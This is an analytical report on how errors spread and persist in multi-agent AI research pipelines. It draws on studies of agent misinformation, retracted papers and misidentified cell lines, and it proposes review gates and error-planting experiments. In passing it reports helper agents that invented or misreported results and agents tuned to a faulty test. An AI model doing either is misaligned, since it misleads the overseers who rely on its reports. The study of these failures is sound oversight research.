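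### Errors that agents pass to one another

Agents in conversation seem much worse at dropping an error. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) planted a single false claim in groups of agents and tracked how many adopted it. An agent counted as adopting the claim if it repeated the claim or drew a conclusion that depended on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it.

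They model the spread much as an epidemiologist would model an infection. In each round, an agent that holds the claim passes it to a given reader with probability β, and an agent that holds it drops it with probability δ. If sᵢ is the probability that agent i holds the claim now, the probability in the next round is

(1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂)...],

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the probabilities for the agents whose messages agent i reads. Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ to what they observed.

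| How the agents communicate | β | δ | Share holding the false claim at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through one central agent | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| In successive layers | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| In layers, with messages within each layer | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Directly with one another | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The values of δ are worrying because even at 0.025, an agent would need about 27 rounds to have a 50% chance of dropping the claim, and the others could convince it again afterwards. The agents that communicated directly were the least easily persuaded by any single message, but they received the claim from several others. An agent that reads five others who all hold it has a 1 − 0.63⁵ ≈ 90% chance of adopting it in one round. However, when Xie and colleagues added software that traced each claim back through the messages and intervened, it kept the error from taking hold in at least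 89% of runs.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT studied the mistakes that agents make unprompted and found much smaller effects. They compared single agents with four kinds of agent group on six benchmarks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, and gave each arrangement the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

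Kim and colleagues report that agents working separately amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a group whose coordinator checks the work. These figures estimate, from the text of the agents' logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. The groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The agents working separately never saw one another's work, so no error could have spread between them. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the groups, such as efficiency, amplification on its own didn't significantly predict how well a group performed.

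In the groups that did check each other's work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average. With a coordinator, agents overlooked earlier information 8.3% of the time, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for a single agent. Accumulated numerical errors, such as those from rounding or converting units, fell less, from 20.9–24.1% to 18.3%. This smaller drop is a concern for research because many of the results that agents reuse are numbers.

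The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Xie and colleagues asked whether agents came to believe a planted claim, while Kim and colleagues asked whether a group failed at tasks where it could search the web, run code and see what happened. Most corrections may come from contact with something outside the conversation. Research agents get that contact whenever they run an experiment, but an experiment corrects only the claims it tests. In the 71% example, nothing that agents B and C measured could have revealed that the baseline was wrong.

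A laboratory may be able to find the weak points in its workflow in advance. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how agents respond to faulty input and used those measurements to predict how errors would spread through a whole workflow. They tested the method on three Qwen models, six workflows and ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with what happened, where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. Nobody has tried the method on agents that choose their own experiments.

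### Promising ideas that agents dropped

Open-ended research has no answer key, so in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. The team, led from Princeton University, gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, and the original authors graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models can take on, and the other was how to detect when a tabular model's input data no longer resemble the data it was built on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, computing credits and $3,000 for model calls.

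The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without help. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas but soon rejected them after tests on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets. In the project on tables, the agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It had 110 hours left but never reconsidered. It argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper reporting the negative result. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that inference "a huge leap". The agents tended to try their most ambitious idea first, so a series of hasty rejections left them with their weakest one.

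Noticing the problem didn't lead to a correction. The agent's own AI reviewer objected that the failure of six statistics the agent had designed doesn't prove a general rule, which was close to Nguyen's criticism. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither went back to look for a new approach. Counting noticed errors would therefore overstate how many get corrected.

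Some errors were corrected when someone had a reason to test the claim again. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the lead agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught each case before the final draft. In the personas project, the agent overturned its own main claim when it gave a rival method the same training budget. A method from Anthropic's April project showed no clear gain when researchers tried it on a production model.

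Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went on trying different hypotheses, so little was left when it began to test one at scale. It also reported a negative result, although it did find a real dataset to work with.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to deliver a paper and couldn't abstain, which may have pushed one of them towards a negative result. No one showed that the dropped ideas would have worked, but they resembled the authors' early ideas, which suggests that they deserved a better test. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by two members of the team, calls the findings tentative and acknowledges that its writers are known for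 their position in the debate over self-improving AI. The team plans further tests with newer models.

### Why false failures last

When other agents build on a result wrongly reported as a success, one of them may eventually get a result that doesn't fit. If an approach is wrongly reported as a failure, no one builds on it, so there is no later result to contradict the report.

Suppose three of ten ideas are good, and a quick test passes 40% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. On average, it passes 1.2 good ideas and 0.35 bad ones. Follow-up work will probably expose the bad ideas that passed, but nobody follows up the 1.8 good ideas that the test rejected. These outnumber the good ideas it passed and make up about a fifth of all the ideas it rejected.

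Sharing results can make agents more likely to miss a good idea. If each test has a 60% chance of missing it, the chance that nine agents testing separately all miss it is 0.6⁹, or about 1%. If the other eight accept the first agent's result without testing the idea themselves, the chance is 60%. Nine separate tests take nine times as much work, and they help less if every agent uses the same poor dataset.

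A cheaper remedy is to record how strong a test each idea failed. Agents could then treat an idea that failed on fifty synthetic examples as still open, and the laboratory could reserve part of its budget for retesting such ideas on better data. The two Opus agents could have afforded the retests, since both finished with more than half of their model-call budget unspent.

### Planting errors in a running pipeline

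None of these studies follows an error through weeks of research in which agents build on one another's results. Records of existing systems can't replace such a study, because they don't identify errors that nobody noticed. Independent checks that might reveal those errors are also rare. Ding and colleagues found nine systems that ran a closed research loop, and only one, which predates language-model agents, had an externally validated check inside the loop.

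Researchers could settle the matter by planting errors of their own. Zhou and the team behind DiscoveryAgent both planted faults to test a checker, but they handed the checker the work to examine. In a running pipeline, somebody first has to suspect that something is wrong. The experiment would go roughly like this:

1. Start several copies of a pipeline from the same state, with nine agents in each, and let them run for ten days. Plant errors in some copies and leave the others clean. One pair isn't enough, because two copies will drift apart by chance.
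2. Plant errors of the kinds that agents make, such as a script that miscounts, a fault in a shared function, a sound number with an unsound conclusion, and a failure reported after too small a test. Vary when they appear and how many other results use them.
3. Don't tell the agents or the reviewers what the errors are or when they appear.
4. For each error, record who found it, how many generations had passed, how many descendants it had by then, and whether anyone went on to repair them.

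False failures also need a different measure, since people may never find them. The researchers would count how many later experiments return to the abandoned idea and compare that number with the number in the clean copies.

At the Anthropic project's price of $22 per agent-hour, each run would cost about $47,500, and ten runs about $475,000. If the researchers planted 50 errors and the pipelines found 35, the estimated detection rate would be 70%, give or take about 13 percentage points. The margin would be wider if errors in the same run tended to be found together. The researchers would also have to keep all the affected copies' output out of real work.

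The detection rate per generation matters most. If each generation exposes half of the remaining errors, fewer than 2% remain after six generations, or one day at the four-hour cycle, and late review does little harm. If each generation exposes 5%, about 74% remain after the same period. The rate may also fall over time as agents find the easy errors first, in which case results from early generations would overstate how many errors are corrected later. If people find most of the errors, a laboratory that removes human review to save time will also lose most of its error correction.

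## Whether a withdrawn result can be fully removed

Rollback gives people a second chance to intervene after they have missed a fault, but only if withdrawing the result also removes its effects. Scientists have withdrawn published results for decades, so there is good evidence on how much of a result's influence a withdrawal usually removes.

### Retracted papers

Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 papers that journals retracted between 2000 and 2021 with other papers from the same journals and years. In each of the five years before retraction, the retracted papers received about 1.3 times as many citations as the others. That ratio fell to 0.66 in the year after retraction and 0.47 in the year after that, but the retracted papers still gained about two citations each in that second year.

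Studies of single fields are less encouraging. In the humanities, *A quantitative and qualitative open citation analysis of retracted articles* (2021) found no average drop in citations after retraction. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* reports that, of 792 retracted articles, 621 received citations after retraction and 238 received more after it than before. Such counts partly reflect how long each article had been available before and after its retraction, so the matched comparison is a better guide.

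Most citations published after a retraction don't mention it. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, searched about two million open-access articles for sentences citing the 7,813 papers that the PubMed database listed as retracted in August 2020. Of the 13,252 such sentences published after the year of retraction, only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged it. The rate is higher for famous cases. Among citations from 2011 to 2018 of Andrew Wakefield's paper linking a vaccine to autism, 72% acknowledged the retraction, but a miscounted benchmark score is unlikely to get that much publicity.

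A citation without a warning may be harmless if it only supplies background. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, had an AI model read a small sample of late citations. Of the 24 whose content it could confirm, 15 relied on the retracted paper's results, though the exercise did not meet the quality standard Gracia had set beforehand.

A complete dependency record would make it easy to find the affected papers, but someone would still have to work out which of them are wrong. By January 2024, 218,561 biomedical papers in Mohasel Arjomandi's data cited a paper that a journal had already retracted. Journals retracted 683 of them (0.3%) by October 2026. That is almost nine times the rate for other papers, but it still makes a link a reason to look and not a verdict. (Some of the rest may be wrong without anyone having checked.)

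Medicine already has something close to such a record. A meta-analysis pools the results of several trials and lists every trial it uses. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, identified 1,330 retracted trials and recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without them. The pooled effect changed direction in 8.4% of cases and gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. Most conclusions therefore survived, and outsiders could tell which ones did. Yet *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after a retraction. Hardly anyone redid the analysis, even though the inputs were on record. A pipeline has an advantage because software can start the recalculation without waiting for a volunteer.

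### Mislabelled cells

Biologists have a similar problem with cell lines, populations of cells that laboratories grow indefinitely and share. Some lines are not the cells named on their labels, often because a more vigorous line has overgrown the original. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, studied 451 misidentified lines with no known authentic stock. They found 32,755 articles that cited the paper announcing one of these lines or named the line in the title, abstract or keywords. Those articles had received over 500,000 citations, excluding self-citations. Up to a tenth of the articles may not belong in the set, but the search also missed articles that name the cells only in the main text.

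Horbach and Halffman then followed three cases in detail.

| Cell line | What the cells really were | Articles found | Published after the exposure | Awareness in later articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALVA-31, a prostate cancer line | Another prostate cancer line, PC-3 | 56 | 22 | 2 of the 22 mentioned it |
| Four lines from the thymus | Liver cancer | 69 | 43 | None of the 13 most recent articles that used the cells mentioned it |
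| JCA-1, a prostate cancer line | Bladder cancer | 64 | 18 | 3 of the 18 showed it |

A complete record would have identified these articles without a search. Deciding what to do with them takes knowledge of the experiments. Many findings on ALVA-31 may stand, because the cells did come from a human prostate cancer. But one team used PC-3 to check that its ALVA-31 results weren't specific to one type of cell, and so compared a cell line with itself. A graph that listed the two lines as independent support would have kept the team's conclusion.

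The record also wouldn't have removed ALVA-31 from laboratories, which had their own stocks. Some published work on the cells 15 years after the line was exposed as misidentified. Similarly, an agent with a private copy of every finding in its sandbox could keep using a withdrawn one. Horbach and Halffman recommend putting warnings beside the old articles and keeping a "paper trail" for each cell line that covers its origin, tests and experiments.

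A check before publication doesn't depend on authors noticing a warning. *Cell line authentication* describes three years of such checks on 747 manuscripts before peer review. Of the 4,138 human cell lines in them, 216 were misidentified. A public database lists 126 of the 216 as having no authentic stock.

### Memory, models and tests

When a result is withdrawn, deleting the faulty file is easier than removing its effects. In Zhou's astrophysics pipeline, for example, each new tool enters as a single commit, so a person can remove it in one operation. But other parts of the pipeline may already have incorporated the tool's output.

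Agents' notes are the nearest of these. After reading B's and C's reports, an agent might write in its memory file that longer training helps. The note doesn't include the 71% figure, so a search for that number won't find it. The agent will still read the note at the start of every session. Encyclopedias have the same weakness. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) counts a citation as problematic even if an editor added it before the retraction. In that case, the retraction makes the article misleading even though its text hasn't changed.

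A laboratory can attach to each note a list of the results it relies on and rebuild the note when one of them is withdrawn. It can also use agents without memory where the risk is high. Zhou's code reviewer keeps no memory between submissions, because earlier research found that a claim of prior approval makes reviewing agents more likely to approve vulnerable code. However, the reviewer also loses useful information this way.

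Trained models are harder to correct. Gracia found about 12,200 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. For 79% of a sample of these, the collection contained no mention of the retraction. A laboratory that withdraws a published result can't remove it from other developers' training data.

A model doesn't necessarily learn a false text that appears in its training data. Gracia compared a legal language model, trained on a collection with nearly 2,000 uncorrected errors in EU law, with the general model it was built from. The legal model favoured the erroneous version in 53.0% of 1,602 pairs of passages and the general model in 54.6%, so there was no sign that the extra training had taught it the errors. This tested single passages in a large body of text. A false finding that determines which data or method a laboratory uses could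 have a much larger effect.

The surest way to remove such an effect is to return to a checkpoint from before the false result was used and train again. If faulty data entered a seven-day run at the start of the third day, the laboratory has to repeat five days of training, or all seven if the data were mixed in throughout. Any later model that learned from the first one's output also has to be retrained from a checkpoint that predates that output. Retraining without the faulty data doesn't correct settings that were chosen using a false result. In the earlier six-result example, the learning rate came from a faulty test, so a laboratory that retrained at the same rate would keep part of the error.

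Machine unlearning is an attempt to avoid retraining by adjusting the finished model until it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The obvious way to check the adjustment is to compare the model with one retrained without the data, but this requires the same retraining that unlearning was meant to avoid. A laboratory could make the comparison on small models and hope that the method works as well on large ones. The comparison also has to cover more than direct questions about the withdrawn result, because a model that no longer repeats a false claim may still act on things it learned from work that relied on the claim.

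Correcting a claim whenever an agent uses it takes less work than changing the model. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is close to chance. When labels gave the dates and identified the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time and the smallest chose it 65% of the time. Attaching withdrawal notices to old claims might therefore work well, at least where the software can tell which claim an agent is about to use. However, the labels made the choice easy, and an AI model did nearly all of the study's reading and judging. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops the measuring instrument used in the study.

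Tests can preserve a false result too. If a laboratory had believed agent A, it might have set a test to accept any method that scored above 71%. The test would have accepted B's 73% although the true baseline was 74%, and would have kept doing so after A's post was removed. A person can correct that threshold in a minute. But if agents have spent days tuning their methods to a faulty test, they have learned how to score well on it, and someone may have to write a new one.

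### Dropped ideas and decisions already taken

When agents drop an idea because of a false result, there may be no file to restore once the result is withdrawn. In the five-agent loop that trained faults out of small models, each agent ranked several candidate methods before it picked one. If a log keeps the whole ranking and the reasons for it, software can find the candidates that were rejected because of a result withdrawn later and put them back in the queue, but it can't find ideas that the agents never listed.

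Withdrawing a result can also harm related work. Mohasel Arjomandi cites research by Azoulay and colleagues which found that articles related to a retracted one lose 5–10% of their citations, and that fewer new articles and less funding enter the field. Some of the neglected work was presumably sound.

Decisions based on a result can remain in effect after the result is withdrawn. Xu and colleagues found 68 systematic reviews whose conclusions changed substantially when retracted trials were excluded, and 157 clinical guideline documents had used evidence from these reviews. Half of the trials had been in the literature for more than 21 months before they were retracted. Revising a guideline changes how doctors treat future patients but can't undo the treatment that earlier patients received. Similarly, a laboratory manager might close a project because of a result that is later withdrawn,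 when the project's staff have already moved to other work.

### Workflows that resume after a failure

Software can at least stop new work from starting on a bad result. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, Harbin Institute of Technology, September 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that does this for agents in business software. Before an agent changes a database, the application specifies exactly which changes it approves. EffectMatch makes the change provisionally, compares all of its effects with the approved changes, and saves it only if they match. It also saves the verdict, so that a program that starts later can check whether it may continue. On 12 tasks with independently specified outcomes, EffectMatch rejected all 117 incorrect results and saved all 36 correct ones.

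To test what happens after a crash, Zhang and colleagues ran each of 18 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks five times in each of six scenarios, for a total of 540 executions. After each execution, two new processes read the saved records and checked whether dependent work could start, giving 1,080 continuation checks.

| Scenario (90 executions each) | Correct result saved | Dependent work released |
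|---|---|---|
| The run finished normally | 90 | 90 |
| It stopped before saving the change | 0 | 0 |
| It stopped after saving the change but before saving the verdict | 90 | 0 |
| It stopped after saving both | 90 | 90 |
| It left out the first write and stopped before saving the change | 0 | 0 |
| It left out the first write and stopped after saving the verdict | 35 | 35 |

No dependent work started on an incorrect result. In 35 executions of the last scenario, the missing write did not affect the outcome, and EffectMatch let those executions continue. The drawback was in the third scenario, where 90 correct results had to wait for someone to reconcile the records.

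A separate set of 80 cases tested workflows of different shapes, including chains, branches and steps that merge. When a step failed partway through, EffectMatch kept the completed steps before it and stopped the failed step and everything that depended on it. A research pipeline needs the same behaviour after a withdrawal, but these cases were easier than research because the application knew the right outcome in advance and the fault came to light before dependent steps had run. The experiments didn't include a result that had passed its check and turned out to be wrong a day later.

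EffectMatch also could not undo changes already made in other systems. In 40 runs on the code-hosting site GitHub, the experimenters altered an issue's title after the agent's request. EffectMatch detected every mismatch and blocked the next step, but the altered title stayed in place. Reversing such a change requires a new action with its own approval, and it may be impossible to reverse a sent email or a finished laboratory experiment.

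### What provenance records miss

Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study that traced one retracted paper through two generations of citations. Of 161 papers in the second generation, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. Checking only their reference lists for retractions would have missed the problem in all 23. A search through the whole citation graph would have found them, because each cited a paper that cited the original, but it would not have reached someone who heard the finding at a conference and used it without a citation.

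Agents and the people who work with them also pick up ideas without recording a link to the source, as the NVIDIA agents did from their neighbours' running programs and the analysts did in the coin-flip experiment. A laboratory could count everything an agent has read as an input, but the record would then be nearly complete and not very useful. If nine agents each read every finding and together produce 54 results a day, a fault discovered in one finding 24 hours after it was shared would put all 54 results under suspicion, even if only three of them used that finding.

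Zhou's pipeline is stricter. A file or web page that an agent has merely read can't support a number in a report, so a withdrawn claim on a web page can't enter the results as a measurement. The claim can still influence which analysis the agent runs. This is usually less harmful, because a sound measurement remains sound even if the agent had a bad reason for making it. The harm becomes serious if the false claim also determined when the agent stopped collecting data or which of several outcomes it reported.

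### A gate before the step that can't be undone

How much a withdrawal can repair determines where a gate is worth its delay. Let e be the chance that a result is faulty, c the chance that a reviewer at the gate would catch the fault, H the harm if the fault gets through, r the share of that harm that a later rollback would undo on average, and d the cost of waiting. The gate pays if

e × c × (1 − r) × H > d.

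Suppose that e is 10%, c is 80%, H is $50,000 and d is $1,000. If rollback undoes 99% of the harm, the gate saves $40 on average, which is less than d, so it isn't worthwhile. If rollback undoes nothing, the gate saves $4,000 on average. It breaks even at r = 75%. Undetected faults also lower r, so if later work exposes only half of all faults, r can't exceed 50%, however thorough the clean-up is.

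The gate therefore belongs immediately before any step whose effects the laboratory can't withdraw, because a later gate can't prevent those effects. Placing it any earlier would hold up experiments that could safely continue and may produce evidence about the result under review. Fareed's rule covers which steps may start early, and this extends it to everything that people and agents do with a result. The laboratory has to begin the review well before the step is due, or it will be tempted to skip the review.

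Some steps look reversible but aren't. If a laboratory deletes checkpoints after ten days, it can't return to the state before a fault that it discovers eleven days later. Steps can also have unintended effects. In one example in *Beyond Approved Actions*, marking an invoice as paid also triggers a notification that no one approved. If such a notification goes to a customer, what looked like a reversible database update can't be fully undone.

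Supporters of optimistic reuse can accept this rule, since most of them would already hold back a payment or a publication. The remaining dispute is over how well withdrawal cleans up posts in a shared forum, notes in agents' memory and data for the next model. If it works well, agents can use unreviewed results freely until the next training run or publication, but if it doesn't, posting a result is already irreversible.

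### Measuring what is left

An experiment could settle this by comparing three groups of pipelines that start from the same state. The first group never sees a certain false result. The second sees it, and after a set delay the researchers withdraw it and carry out the full clean-up. The third sees it and keeps it. The researchers then count how often later conclusions in each group depend on the false claim or repeat it. If those rates are n, w and f, the share of the influence that survives withdrawal is

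(w − n)/(f − n).

If the rates were 2%, 8% and 60%, the share would be 6/58, or about 10%. As in the experiment with planted errors, each group would need several pipelines. For a four-in-five chance of telling 8% from 2%, the researchers would need about 200 independent conclusions in each of the first two groups.

Researchers would have to measure the withdrawn result's remaining influence separately for memory, trained models and dropped ideas, since a clean-up might work for one and fail for another. They should also vary the delay before withdrawal. If very little influence survives even after a day's delay, agents can safely share results before review. If the surviving share grows with every cycle, review has to happen before agents post results to the forum.
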